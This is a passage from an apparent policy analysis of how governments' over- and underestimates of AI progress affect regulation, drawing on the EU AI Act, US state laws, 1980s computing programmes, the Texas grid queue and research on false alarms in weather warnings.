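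A fixed computing threshold can become outdated as developers find ways to achieve the same capabilities with less computing power. If the computing power needed halved every year, dangerous capabilities that require 2 × 10^26 operations today would require only 10^26, the threshold, in one year and half that in two. New York's original bill partly addressed this by also covering smaller models trained to imitate larger ones, a technique called distillation. A legislature that expected slow progress would see less need for such a provision.

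The Illinois bill contains some protection against lock-in. Every year the responsible agency must recommend any updates it thinks the law needs, and developers can comply by meeting a federal standard that is at least as strict. But the bill bars cities and counties from regulating these models, so they can't experiment with stricter rules.

Australia may soon provide a test of whether voluntary schemes set the terms of later laws. In September, OpenAI said it would publicly report incidents within six business days if they were ready for disclosure, and within 12 if they needed a minor investigation. The Australian government plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027, and Kwon told the parliamentary inquiry that OpenAI would support mandatory reporting. If the legislation adopts OpenAI's deadlines even though New York law already sets shorter ones, that would be evidence that a company's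 voluntary promise had become the baseline.

So far, much of the wording and most of the numbers in later American laws have come from the first statute. It is too early to conclude that a government can't replace a weak law, because the oldest of these laws has been in force only since January 2026. There is also no evidence that California's legislators chose weaker rules because they expected AI to progress slowly.

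### Politics or low estimates?

Governments may have been slow for reasons that no forecast would have changed. A New York Times report, carried by The Indian Express in September 2026, contains detailed evidence for this objection. It is based on more than 20 interviews with lawmakers, technologists and policy experts, but it isn't a representative survey of governments.

The clearest example comes from the US Congress. In April, Anthropic warned that its Mythos model was too dangerous to release to the public because it was so good at finding software vulnerabilities. Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, quickly drafted a bill to require safety testing. Some of their colleagues wanted to wait until after the November elections, and others didn't want to restrict an industry that Trump wanted unregulated. Members argued over details amid heavy lobbying.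 Five months later no vote was in sight, even though models from three companies had by then hacked other organisations.

Competition has a similar effect. The European Commission's leaders have been debating whether stricter rules would damage Europe's economy if other countries didn't follow. An official could worry about this even with an accurate forecast of AI progress.

Other testimony does suggest that estimates were too low. Valérie Hayer, a member of the European Parliament, said that when legislators adopted the EU's AI Act in 2024, "we couldn't even conceive of what AI is now able to do." Darren Jones, a British MP who worked on technology policy in government, gave a third explanation, that governments think in years and aren't set up to keep pace with AI. Even with a good forecast and plenty of political will, a government can take 18 months to get to the point where its first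 auditor starts work.

Comparing governments that had the same information helps to separate these causes. Illinois, New York and Congress could all read the same forecasts and news reports, but only the states passed laws, so differences in politics probably explain much of that contrast. Politics is a weaker explanation for delays after the laws passed. Illinois' act had bipartisan support, yet its audits won't start until 2028.

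Officials' responses to new information are harder to interpret. If low estimates were the main obstacle to action, evidence of faster progress should lead to action. Australia set up a taskforce and planned legislation after the Medicare breach. Mint's *How to stop doomscrolling about AI* reports that in late November, UK Prime Minister Andy Burnham promised to put AI safeguards at the centre of the country's 2027 G20 presidency. But a public scandal both raises officials' estimates of AI and makes doing nothing politically riskier, so we can't tell from either response which of the two mattered.

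Dated records would be more useful. If an agency's planning papers gave the growth rate it expected and the start date it chose as a result, a reviewer could calculate when it would have started if it had expected the correct rate. The time between the two dates would be the delay caused by the low estimate. If officials had received a high estimate and postponed the work anyway, the reviewer could rule out the estimate as the cause.

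The causes of delay also overlap. A legislator who in April preferred to wait until after the November elections was, in effect, assuming that a delay of about seven months would do little harm. At a seven-month doubling time, AI systems' time horizon would double while Congress waited, and at a four-month doubling time it would more than triple. Lobbying for delay is easier when the official forecast makes delay look harmless. A higher forecast would weaken the case for delay, but it wouldn't change the minds of legislators who oppose regulation regardless of what AI can do.

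## What does it cost when estimates are too high?

A government that expects AI to improve faster than it does may spend money preparing for capabilities that arrive late or never, or write rules for systems that nobody has built. It then can't spend that money on other things, and the public goes without products that the rules delay. Two programmes from the 1980s are the best-documented case of misspent money. The EU's AI Act, the most obvious candidate for premature regulation, only partly fits that description.

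### The response to Japan's Fifth Generation project

In 1982, Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year attempt to build computers for artificial intelligence. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) reports that many members of Congress found the project more alarming than the Soviet Union. In 1983 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, launched the Strategic Computing Initiative, which aimed to build machines that could see, hear, speak and think like a person. To win political support, DARPA also promised a vehicle that could drive itself, an automated assistant for pilots and a system for managing battles.

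DARPA spent just over $1 billion on the programme between 1983 and 1993 and never achieved machine intelligence. Its computers became much faster, but researchers failed to produce a general-purpose expert system (a program that reasons from specialists' rules) or a vision program that could consistently interpret camera images. The self-driving vehicle depended on vision, so faster processors weren't enough to make it work. DARPA cancelled both the vehicle and the pilot's assistant.

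The plan also largely ignored computer networks, the technology that turned out to matter most. *Billion-buck voyage into unknown*, Times Higher Education's review of Roland and Shiman's book, points out that the programme did so even though its founder, Robert Kahn, had helped develop the internet's protocols. The National Science Foundation took over the lead in funding networks, which limited the damage.

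Defenders of the programme cite its by-products. Its work on speech recognition and language met or exceeded the goals set in 1983, and the navy got two useful planning systems. A chip-making service called MOSIS let university researchers have their designs manufactured. Some supporters say that DART, software for planning military logistics, contributed enough to the 1991 Gulf War to justify everything the programme spent on AI. Roland and Shiman repeat this claim but give no calculation. They also report that America's lead over Japan in AI and software grew during the decade, though many other programmes contributed, and even some supporters thought Japan had been heading in the wrong direction.

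Fear of Japan was only one reason for the spending. Roland and Shiman also point to President Reagan's defence build-up, a belief among DARPA's computer scientists that their field was ready for rapid advances, and the partnership between Kahn and DARPA's director, Robert Cooper. Researchers used the Japanese threat to get more money. Some of the billion dollars would probably have gone to computer research without the scare, so the overestimate probably cost less than the full sum.

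Britain's response was the Alvey programme, which ministers announced on 28 April 1983. It was to cost about £350 million over five years, of which the government would pay about £200 million. Hansard (1983), the official record of Parliament, shows that when a member of the House of Lords asked how much Japan was spending, Lord Trefgarne, for the government, had no reliable figures beyond those in the committee report that had proposed the programme. Opposition speakers complained that the government had taken eight months to respond and was offering about £34 million less than the committee wanted, but none of them asked whether the Japanese project was likely to work.

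The government also said that its share would not add to existing budgets over the planning period, so departments had to take the money from other spending. If the threat was exaggerated, that money was misallocated. By July 1985, departments had allocated £133 million to 192 projects (Hansard, 1985).

Ministers did guard against waste in one way, by capping the state's share of the cost of industrial projects at 50%. The committee had suggested 90% for some projects, but ministers thought companies with little of their own money at stake might do research for its own sake. Under the cap, a company that doubted the forecasts could decline to pay its half.

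Praise for Alvey has focused on how it organised research. The Scientist's *Alvey Provides Model for Collaboration* credits it with getting competing companies, universities and government to work together, and with drawing leading scientists back to Britain. Treleaven's *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project* likewise says that the Japanese project's main effect abroad was on how governments organised research. Ministers had wanted collaboration mainly as a way to create products that could compete in world markets, and better collaboration doesn't show that they got those products.

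### The Texas grid queue

Texas is a current example of planning around inflated numbers. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs the state's main power grid and forecasts its electricity demand. By July 2026, companies had asked to connect projects that would draw 474 gigawatts, about 90% of it for data centres, according to POWER's *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* (2026). That was more than five times the grid's record demand.

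| Figure | Gigawatts |
|---|---|
| Record demand, July 2026 | 91 |
| ERCOT's adjusted planning forecast for 2031, made in 2025 | 150 to 156 |
| Forecast for 2031 from utilities' figures, made in 2025 | 218 |
| ERCOT's preliminary forecast for 2032, made in April 2026 | 368 |
| Requests in the queue, July 2026 | 474 |

When ERCOT (2026) published the 368-gigawatt forecast, its chief executive said he believed the figure was too high, but ERCOT had limited freedom to lower it. Lamb and Morris (2025), in *Long-term Load Forecast for 2025*, explain that the state's forecasting process requires ERCOT to accept the figures that utilities' officers attest to, even though it has little data to check them. KEDT's *As data centers seek to tap Texas' energy* (2026) reports that a company could join the queue just by filling in a form. Speculators joined before they had the financing or approvals to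 build anything.

ERCOT has tried to correct for this. In 2025 its forecasters used past experience to cut the expected demand of new data centres to 49.8% of what developers had requested. If a project was backed only by a utility officer's letter, they then took 55.4% of that reduced figure, so a 100-megawatt data centre of that kind counted as less than 28 megawatts. ERCOT's *2025 RTP Load Update* (2025) shows that the state regulator let planners use a forecast adjusted by these percentages.

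ERCOT's *Proposal to Adjust 2026 Long-Term Load Forecast* (2026) recommended basing the new forecast on projects that had passed a screening process called Batch Zero. Developers had to put up $50,000 for each megawatt they requested, or $3.75 million for a 75-megawatt project. Like Alvey's 50% rule, this made people risk their own money on optimistic claims. KERA News' *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers* (2026) reports that, in the preliminary results, 362 projects with requests totaling 191.8 gigawatts were included and 373 with requests totaling more than 300 gigawatts were left out. Some of the projects left out may still be real, and their developers can apply in a later round.

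The inflated queue has already caused delays. ERCOT must check whether the local grid can supply each project, but every new request nearby changes the answer. Joshua Rhodes, a researcher at the University of Texas, calls this a "never-ending re-study loop" in KERA News' *As data centers flock to Texas* (2026). A data-centre industry group said some projects that had met every requirement had been waiting for years. If Texas built for the full forecast, it could also end up with unneeded power lines and plants.

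The size of the queue has also helped cause restrictions on data centres. Governor Greg Abbott cited it in August when he ordered an audit of every proposed data centre. In September he told the state's environmental regulator to approve none until the audit was finished. FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* reports that reviews have since resumed. His elected successor, Gina Hinojosa, has promised a moratorium, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). Residents also object to the noise and water use, so a smaller queue might not have prevented any of these measures.

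The Texas case shows what happens when an official body has to base its estimates on claims from companies that gain from high ones. The same could happen to an agency that relied on AI developers' forecasts. But the case doesn't show that anyone has overestimated AI capability, because demand for power depends on how many people use AI, how efficient the chips are and whether developers can raise money. AI systems could become much more capable even if Texas builds only a tenth of the data centres in its queue.

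### Rules written too early: the EU AI Act

Legislators who write a rule before the technology exists have to guess what it should cover, when duties should begin and what companies should have to do. For example, they might expect customer-service chatbots to start acting on their own, and so require each one to have an independently tested emergency shutdown. If chatbots never act on their own, companies still pay for the tests. The rule's definition of a chatbot may also stay in use after the fear has passed, because companies and inspectors will have organised their work around it.

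The European Commission's draft AI Act of April 2021 shows how quickly such definitions can become outdated. It defined AI by a list of programming techniques and classified systems largely by their intended purpose, so software for screening job applicants counted as high-risk. It had no rules for general-purpose models, which are hard to classify by purpose because the same model can screen applicants, write poems and fix code. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while legislators were still negotiating. The Act they adopted in 2024 had a new definition of AI and a separate chapter on general-purpose models.

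Most of the high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, and those for AI built into regulated products a year later. A law that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved these dates to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review. Companies that prepared on time paid for compliance up to 16 months before they needed it, while slower competitors saved money, which may encourage more companies to wait next time.

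The Commission proposed the postponement largely because the technical standards that companies needed weren't ready. The duties, which the EU imposed in 2024, cover uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, which were already common in 2021 and didn't depend on a forecast of fast progress. The EU's reluctance to enforce them two years later is therefore weak evidence that it had overestimated AI. Nor had the Commission decided that AI was less dangerous than it had thought. Satariano and Kang, in *As AI accelerates, governments are increasingly being left behind*, describe a meeting of its senior officials in September 2026 at which some raised concerns about growing risks.

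The Act is better evidence of underestimation than of overestimation. Its 2021 draft lacked rules for general-purpose models, so legislators had to add a chapter for systems that were more versatile than the draft allowed for. This fits Valérie Hayer's admission that they hadn't conceived of what AI can do now. If the drafters had expected too much of AI, the draft would have contained duties for capabilities that never arrived. The postponement is mainly evidence that legislators set deadlines before anyone had worked out how companies would meet them. An overestimate could still lead to the same costs, such as wasted preparation and definitions that need rewriting.

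The Act's computing threshold has also become outdated. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25, so the threshold originally covered only a few of the most advanced models. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above it. California, New York and Illinois later chose a threshold ten times as high.

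A fixed threshold can become too lax as training gets more efficient, or too strict as developers spend more on training and models that are no longer exceptional exceed it. The EU can correct an overly strict threshold more easily than it could correct the 2021 definition, because a developer may argue that its model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can change the threshold without a new law.

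### Delayed benefits and the advantage to large firms

When a rule delays a useful product by a year, people lose a year of its benefits, usually without knowing it. Suppose a new diagnostic tool would prevent 400 deaths a year, but a regulator who fears what the tool might do adds two years of review. The delay leads to 800 deaths that the tool would have prevented. If the review would catch a fault that would otherwise kill 2,000 people, the chance of such a fault must be above 40% for the review to save more lives than it loses. A regulator who believes the chance is 50% will require the review, but if the chance is really 5%, the review will cause 700 more deaths than it prevents, on average.

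Good evidence on the size of such losses is scarce, and the closest comes from a different law. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Janssen, Kesler and colleagues found that the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, led about a third of the available apps to leave Google's store after it took effect in 2018, and that the number of new apps fell by half. Users lost the benefits of those apps, but the privacy that people gained has to be set against that loss. The GDPR also wasn't a response to a forecast about AI, so the study shows only that a broad rule can keep many products from reaching the public.

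Karger and colleagues' survey gives a rough upper limit on the cost to the whole economy. Its respondents expected annual American growth to be half a percentage point above the usual medium-run projection. If AI accounted for all of that difference and regulation delayed all of it by a year, output would be about 0.5% lower than without the delay. Real AI laws would cost much less, because they don't apply to most uses of AI.

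Heavy rules can also help large firms, because many compliance costs don't shrink with the size of the company. A €2 million legal and testing bill is 20% of revenue for a company that earns €10 million, and 0.02% for one that earns €10 billion. The GDPR provides some evidence for this too. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) found that websites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers for their EU visitors a week after enforcement began. They tended to keep the biggest suppliers, so concentration in that market rose by 17%. Most of the change had disappeared by the end of 2018, although it lasted in advertising.

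Legislators can reduce this advantage by exempting small companies, as the American state laws do with their revenue threshold. This protects a start-up that builds its own model, though larger developers may still pass on their costs to it.

### Spending that keeps its value

People who favour early preparation reply that much of the money isn't wasted even if AI improves slowly. An agency that hires testers for the systems it expects in 2028 can have them test the systems it has now, which can already break into a government website. Better measurement is useful in either case, because the agency would need it to find out that progress had slowed and it could stop preparing.

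This reply changes the calculation for the ministry that could spend 20 million to protect hospital networks. That spending was worthwhile if the chance of an attack costing 200 million was above 10%. Suppose 8 million of it goes on backups and training that the hospitals would find worth the price anyway. The net cost of preparing is then 12 million, and the threshold falls to 6%.

The Strategic Computing Initiative offers some support for the reply. Kahn wanted to fund a broad base of technology and see which uses became possible, while Cooper wanted specific applications with deadlines. Roland and Shiman conclude that Kahn's view was more realistic. The chip-making service kept its value because researchers could use it for any design, whereas the pilot's assistant depended on several technologies all succeeding. By the same reasoning, an agency that fears it is overestimating AI should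 prefer skilled testers and incident reporting to a costly defence against one predicted capability.

Even general-purpose spending can lose value quickly. DARPA bought its researchers specialised computers for running LISP, a programming language popular in AI, just as the field was moving to ordinary workstations. AI tests also become outdated once the best systems pass them all. An expert who spends three years preparing for an attack that never comes might have spent that time fixing weaknesses that criminals were already using. Useful by-products may not restore an agency's credibility after a false alarm.

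By-products are also easy to find in hindsight. Roland and Shiman note that Congress never demanded an accounting when DARPA quietly dropped its original goal. An agency could avoid this problem by recording, before it spends anything, which purchases it would still want if AI progress stalled and how much it would pay for them. Any preparation spending above that amount is what it could lose from an overestimate.

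## Do false alarms make later warnings less believed?

False alarms sometimes make people respond less to later warnings, but studies disagree about how often this happens and how strong the effect is. If each false alarm makes people only slightly less attentive, an agency can justify dozens of them for the sake of one true warning, but if the effect is large, people will have stopped listening by the time the danger arrives. Most of the measurements come from weather forecasting, which only partly resembles AI forecasting.

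### Laboratory experiments

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz described some of the earliest experiments on false alarms in his 1984 book *Cry Wolf*. He told participants to expect something unpleasant, such as an electric shock, and then cancelled it. When he threatened them again, they showed weaker physical signs of fear. This doesn't prove that people would ignore a later warning, because someone can be less frightened of a tornado and still go down to the cellar.

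LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, studied decisions instead. On each trial, participants saw a forecast of the overnight low temperature and advice from a decision aid, then chose whether to salt a town's roads or risk ice. PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* (2015) reports that 354 people took part and that the researchers called the result the first evidence of a cry-wolf effect from a controlled experiment.

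More false alarms made people follow the advice less, but the effect was only moderate, and reducing the number of false alarms didn't significantly improve compliance. If people have stopped following an agency's warnings, warning a little less often may therefore not be enough to change that. Showing participants the probability of ice worked better, making them more likely to trust the warning and act on it.

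A forecaster who promises ice is plainly wrong if none forms, while one who gives a 30% chance may have been right. A later experiment with a similar game found that the cry-wolf effect was stronger for flat instructions to take precautions than for probabilities, because the instructions sounded falsely certain. Forecasts that combined a probability with a recommendation kept most of the advantages of both.

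People may also stop responding without losing trust in the forecaster. *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014) discusses evidence that people judge a rare event less likely when they learn about it from experience than when they read the odds. Someone who has sat through ten warnings without a storm may still trust the forecasters but feel that storms don't happen here.

### Tornado warnings

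About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, so tornadoes offer a large natural test. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared areas with different false-alarm ratios (the share of warnings that no tornado follows), using casualty records that begin in 1986. Tornadoes killed and injured more people where the ratio was higher, even after accounting for the strength of the tornado and the length of the warning. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) reports that an earlier analysis by Simmons and Sutter put the increase at 29% to 40%. However, casualty records don't show whether the victims ignored a warning.

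Tornado forecasters have since accepted more missed tornadoes in return for fewer false alarms. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, Simmons explains that their skill hadn't changed but they had raised their threshold for issuing a warning. He saw merit in this because he associated false alarms with deaths. If the cry-wolf effect is weak, though, the change leaves more people without a warning and gains little.

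Two surveys that asked people what they had done after a warning led to opposite conclusions. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) reports the second survey.

| | Trainor and colleagues | Lim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| People | 804, by landline telephone | 4,162, through an online survey company |
| Area | 17 places across the United States | 12 south-eastern states |
| Timing | Within about a month of the event | No interviews timed to a recent event |
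| Actual false-alarm ratio | Higher ratio, less protective action | No significant relationship |
| Ratio as people perceived it | No significant relationship | Higher perceived ratio, more protective action |

In the first survey, each extra percentage point in a county's false-alarm ratio was associated with about 2% lower odds of taking any protective action. People in a county with a ratio 10 points higher had 18% lower odds of doing anything and 39% lower odds of taking shelter. Family preparations mattered at least as much. Households without an emergency plan had 54% lower odds of acting, about the same difference as 38 extra points on the false-alarm ratio.

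Yet people didn't know the ratio. About 65% of respondents rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 out of 10, although most of these areas had ratios above 50%. False alarms may shape people's habits without their noticing, or counties with many false alarms may differ in some other way that makes their residents less likely to shelter. The survey covered 804 people but only 17 places, so a few unusual counties could have produced the result, and Trainor and colleagues urge significant caution.

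Lim and colleagues compared far more counties. On average, respondents thought that 39% of local warnings were false alarms, but the true figure was about 87%. Neither a county's true share of false alarms nor its number of warnings predicted whether people acted. After a false alarm, 58% said they would be more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions, although 44% also said they would be more critical. Respondents reported much more relief and gratitude than anger. The researchers advise forecasters to issue a warning when they are undecided.

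Several differences between the surveys could explain the disagreement. People interviewed within a month of a storm probably remember what they did better than people answering a general survey. The first sample was also older, with 31% of respondents over 65, and only 11% of the people sampled completed an interview. In the second survey, the average county had received only about 13 warnings in five years, so its false-alarm ratio was a rough measure of what residents had experienced, and a rough measure can hide a real effect.

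People who perceived more false alarms took more precautions, perhaps because taking precautions makes people notice false alarms. Someone who goes to the cellar at every warning will notice each time that no tornado comes, while a neighbour who sleeps through the warning won't. The finding is therefore weak evidence that false alarms make people more careful.

An agency that warns less often to protect its credibility can still lose credibility if it misses an event. Both surveys cite Ripberger and colleagues (2015), who found that missed tornadoes, like false alarms, reduced trust in the National Weather Service. People who trusted it less were less inclined to respond to future warnings.

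### Israel's mobilisation in 1973

Ministers and officials will often be the ones responding to AI forecasts, and an intelligence failure in Israel shows how a false alarm might affect them. In the spring of 1973, Israel saw signs that Egypt was preparing for war. Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, thought an attack unlikely. David Elazar, the army's chief of staff, was more worried, and Israel carried out an expensive partial mobilisation. No attack came. When Egypt and Syria massed their forces that autumn, Zeira again thought war unlikely, and Israel did not order a general call-up of reserves until the morning of 6 October, hours before the attack.

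The simplest explanation is that the expense of one needless mobilisation made Israel's leaders reluctant to order another. Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, encouraged this view in his memoirs, claiming that the spring scare was a deliberate deception and that Israel's defence minister, Moshe Dayan, later blamed his hesitation in October on the cost of earlier mobilisations. But Sadat had an obvious reason to present events as part of a clever plan. Some historians think Egypt seriously considered attacking in May and postponed the attack, in which case the spring warning may have been sound.

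Historians also disagree about how much the episode mattered. Israel's official inquiry put more weight on military intelligence's fixed belief that Egypt wouldn't go to war until it had aircraft or missiles that could strike deep inside Israel. Officials held that belief before May, so the false alarm didn't create it. The Israeli scholar Uri Bar-Joseph puts much of the blame on Zeira personally, for letting his superiors think that special listening devices were working when he hadn't activated them.

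Even so, the spring alarm probably made Zeira harder to challenge, because he had been right when more worried colleagues were wrong. A false alarm can give sceptics more influence as well as make the people who gave the warning less believed. If an AI agency warns of a capability that doesn't arrive, ministers may start listening to whichever adviser told them not to worry, even if that adviser was right for bad reasons.

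### How many false alarms can an agency afford?

Suppose protection costs 1 million and an attack would cost 100 million. Under the cost-loss rule, protection is worth buying if the chance of an attack is above 1%. An agency that warns at a 1% chance, and estimates that chance correctly, will give about 99 false alarms for every correct warning. The table shows how much of the original response would remain if each false alarm permanently removed a fixed percentage of it.

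| Response lost per false alarm | After 10 | After 30 | After 99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 95% | 86% | 61% |
| 1% | 90% | 74% | 37% |
| 5% | 60% | 21% | 0.6% |

At 0.5%, most of the audience would still respond to the true warning. At 5%, almost nobody would, and the agency would have made its warnings useless by following a sensible rule.

A weak warning does harm mainly by reducing the response to stronger warnings that come later. Suppose an agency is deciding whether to warn of an attack with a 2% chance. If everyone responds, the warning is worth 1 million on average, because it prevents an expected loss of 2 million and protection costs 1 million. Later the agency will have to warn of an attack with a 30% chance, and that warning is worth 29 million. If a false alarm removes 5% of the response, the weak warning will reduce the value of the strong one by about 1.4 million on average,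 so the agency should not warn of the 2% risk. If a false alarm removes only 0.5%, the loss is about 0.14 million and the agency should give both warnings. Roulston and Smith's warning threshold is higher for this reason.

The tornado evidence offers a rough check on these rates. If every false alarm permanently reduced people's response by 5%, people in a county with 20 false alarms would respond about 40% less than people in a county with 10. Lim and colleagues found no sign of a difference that large. Their data are noisy, but a permanent loss of 5% per false alarm looks too high for tornado warnings in the American South-East. People may recover their trust over time or after a true warning.

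There are good reasons to expect false alarms to reduce trust more with AI than with tornadoes. Going to the cellar takes a few minutes, while preparing for an AI capability can take a ministry years and cost millions. About a quarter of tornado warnings come true, so residents regularly see that the system works. An agency that warned of AI capabilities it considered only 1% likely might have to wait a very long time for a warning to come true. Opponents of its warnings, such as companies that want to avoid regulation, would also draw attention to each false alarm.

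### Have AI warnings been false alarms?

The most familiar example is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. The company at first withheld the full version because it feared people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam. It released larger versions in stages and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Critics have since treated the episode as a false alarm, often as if OpenAI had predicted a catastrophe.

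OpenAI had warned about misuse on a much smaller scale, and it gave neither a probability nor a date, so its warning can't be scored as a forecast. The precaution also delayed the full model by only nine months. If the episode made people less likely to believe later warnings, they didn't dismiss all of them, since Anthropic's 2026 warning about Mythos quickly led to a draft bill in Congress.

In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a writer sympathetic to AI safety examined the wider accusation by searching for specific predictions of AI catastrophe that had already failed and asking critics on Twitter for examples. None of the replies qualified. The search was limited, because fewer than 10,000 people saw the request and most of the writer's followers already shared the same concerns.

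The search did find policy proposals that had aged badly. One group had suggested strict rules for models above a computing threshold that publicly available models had already passed. A small chance of great harm can justify a precaution, so proposing to regulate a model isn't the same as predicting that it will cause a disaster. But people who hear the proposal may not make that distinction, and if the model turns out to be harmless, they may remember the proposal's supporters as wrong.

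Critics also compare fears about AI with earlier scares about trains, electricity and particle colliders. The writer found no credible experts who had expected trains or electricity to end the world. When outsiders feared that the Large Hadron Collider would create a black hole, physicists firmly reassured them. But many leading AI researchers are among those warning about AI. They could still be wrong, but this difference makes the earlier scares a poor guide to how likely that is.

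Dated predictions are easier to check, and the dates for several are close. *Consider chilling out in 2028*, a post from mid-2025, proposes that people who focus on AI doom should seriously reconsider if the world in 2028 seems much the same as it did in mid-2025. It describes parents who had heard so many predictions of disaster, including overpopulation and the end of the Mayan calendar, that they dismissed each new one. If that attitude is common, people may believe AI forecasters less because of false alarms that others gave about other subjects.

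The first commenter on the post objects that 2028 is the wrong deadline. Most people the commenter knew with short timelines thought 2032 to 2037 most likely, and even the AI 2027 team put more probability on 2029 than on 2027. Few members of the public will know this. If 2027 passes without superintelligence, many people will call AI 2027 a failed prediction because the year is in its title, even though its team has found that much of the measurable progress it predicted arrived only somewhat late.

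In *Powerless Predictions*, Leicht argues that AI safety advocates have already lost credibility by exaggerating near-term harms in 2023 and 2024. He says they did so because they failed to foresee that AI companies would have good reasons to make their models fairly resistant to misuse. It is plausible that exaggerated warnings reduce credibility, because someone who wants to restrict the release of open models above a certain level will be less persuasive once a developer has released such a model and little has happened.

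Leicht makes this claim in a single clause, without any data. He also blames the advocates' defeats on growing economic interest in AI, political polarisation and the imprecision of computing thresholds. Any of these could have hurt them even if nobody had exaggerated. To separate the causes, someone would have to ask the same officials how much they trusted a group before and after one of its warnings failed, and compare their answers with those of officials who hadn't heard the warning.

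His remedy would increase the number of visible mistakes. He wants each advocacy group to bet on one narrow prediction, such as early job losses or early misuse, and to build its alliances and policies around it. Groups that bet wrongly would become nearly obsolete, but others would be ready when the events they predicted happened. A government with only one official forecaster can't spread the risk this way, because if that agency bets wrongly, there may be no other with the same standing to replace it.

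### How much should a failed warning cost the forecaster?

Some people who worry about AI argue that it is a mistake to punish false alarms so heavily. In the story of the boy who cried wolf, if an attack would be a hundred times worse than a needless trip to the field, the villagers should accept up to 99 false alarms to prevent one attack. If they shame the boy after his first false alarm, he learns to wait until the wolf is very close before calling for help. People who make this argument propose keeping detailed records of forecasts and scoring them instead.

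Suppose one forecaster gives a 20% chance that a dangerous capability will arrive within a year, another gives 2%, and a minister thinks each is equally likely to be right. If the capability doesn't arrive, the minister's confidence in the first forecaster should fall only from 50% to about 45%, because a 20% forecast implies that the capability won't arrive four times out of five. If the same thing happens with ten independent forecasts, confidence should fall from 50% to about 12%. But if the capability does arrive the first time, confidence should rise from 50% to 91%, so one arrival offsets about 11 forecasts in which nothing arrived.

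If a forecaster had said 90% and the event didn't happen, confidence in that forecaster should fall much further, from 50% to about 9%. A minister who hears only "this is coming" can't tell whether the forecaster said 20% or 90%, and may treat a careful 20% estimate as a broken promise.

One objection is that the person giving the warning and the people responding to it may stand to lose different amounts. The shepherd might lose a hundred times as much from an attack as from a false alarm, while his neighbours, who own few sheep, might lose only ten times as much. If there is a 5% chance of a wolf, the shepherd is right to shout and the neighbours are right to stay at home. After enough of these shouts, the neighbours may stay at home even when the chance is 50%. A security ministry and a finance ministry could easily differ in the same way over AI. If the agency publishes the probability,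 each ministry can decide whether it is high enough to act on.

Others reply that the boy who cried wolf was lying, and that forecasters who honestly report what they believe needn't worry much about false alarms, because listeners can learn how to interpret them. Forecasters who inflate a risk to get attention, or play it down to save credibility for later, make that learning harder. But this depends on listeners judging forecasters' records sensibly, and the experiments with roads suggest that ordinary people partly react to the false alarms themselves.

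Scoring forecasters can also reward vagueness, because a prediction that AI will "eventually" cause a disaster can never be proved wrong, unlike one that names a year. A fair scoring system should give no credit for forecasts without a date and a probability. Otherwise, forecasters who make specific, useful predictions will look less reliable than those who make vague ones.

Some warnings look false because people acted on them. Before the year 2000, programmers spent years correcting software that stored only the last two digits of the year. When few serious failures followed, many people concluded that the danger had been imaginary. A warning about AI-assisted attacks on hospitals could look false in the same way if hospitals strengthened their networks and attackers then failed to get in. The agency issuing the warning should state in advance how likely it thinks a successful attack is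 if hospitals prepare and if they don't, so that the warning can be scored. The results of attacks on hospitals that didn't prepare would then provide some evidence of whether the agency was right.

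## Which of the two errors is harder to undo?

An underestimate of AI capability growth is usually harder to undo than an overestimate, because an agency can cancel preparations it doesn't need but can't go back and start earlier. But an overestimate can be just as hard to undo if it leads to a response that can't easily be reversed, such as a ban that makes researchers leave the field.

Reversibility can matter more than the initial size of a harm. A mistake that costs 10 million a year, but that a minister stops after one year, does half as much damage as one that costs 2 million a year for ten years.

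### The value of waiting

Economists worked out the value of reversibility while studying the loss of wild land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, showed that comparing average payoffs makes people too ready to take steps they can't reverse. Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that would run through public forests. The government could put off the road and still build it later, but it couldn't get the old forests back once the road was built.

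In an invented AI version, a government decides whether a company may publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone can copy published weights, so the company can't withdraw them. Publishing brings 10 million in benefits in the first year. After that, it brings another 100 million if the model proves harmless, but costs 80 million if criminals find a serious use for it. Both outcomes are equally likely, and a year of testing would show which one to expect.

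| Choice (figures in millions) | First year | Later, if harmless | Later, if harmful | Average total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish now | 10 | 100 | −80 | 20 |
| Never publish | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Test for a year, then decide | 0 | 100 | 0 | 50 |

Testing first is worth 30 million more than publishing now, because the government can then publish only if the model is harmless. A government that considers only the first two choices will publish now. If the company could withdraw the weights, publishing now would be the best choice, worth 60 million.

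If the government waited a year but learned nothing, it would publish anyway and gain 10 million on average. Learning raises the value of waiting from 10 million to 50 million, and economists call the 40 million difference the option value. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) shows that option value can't be negative, because someone who chooses after learning the facts does at least as well on average as someone who chooses before. In symbols, E[max(A, B)] ≥ max(E[A], E[B]), where A and B are the uncertain payoffs of the two choices. The result holds even if the government is indifferent to risk.

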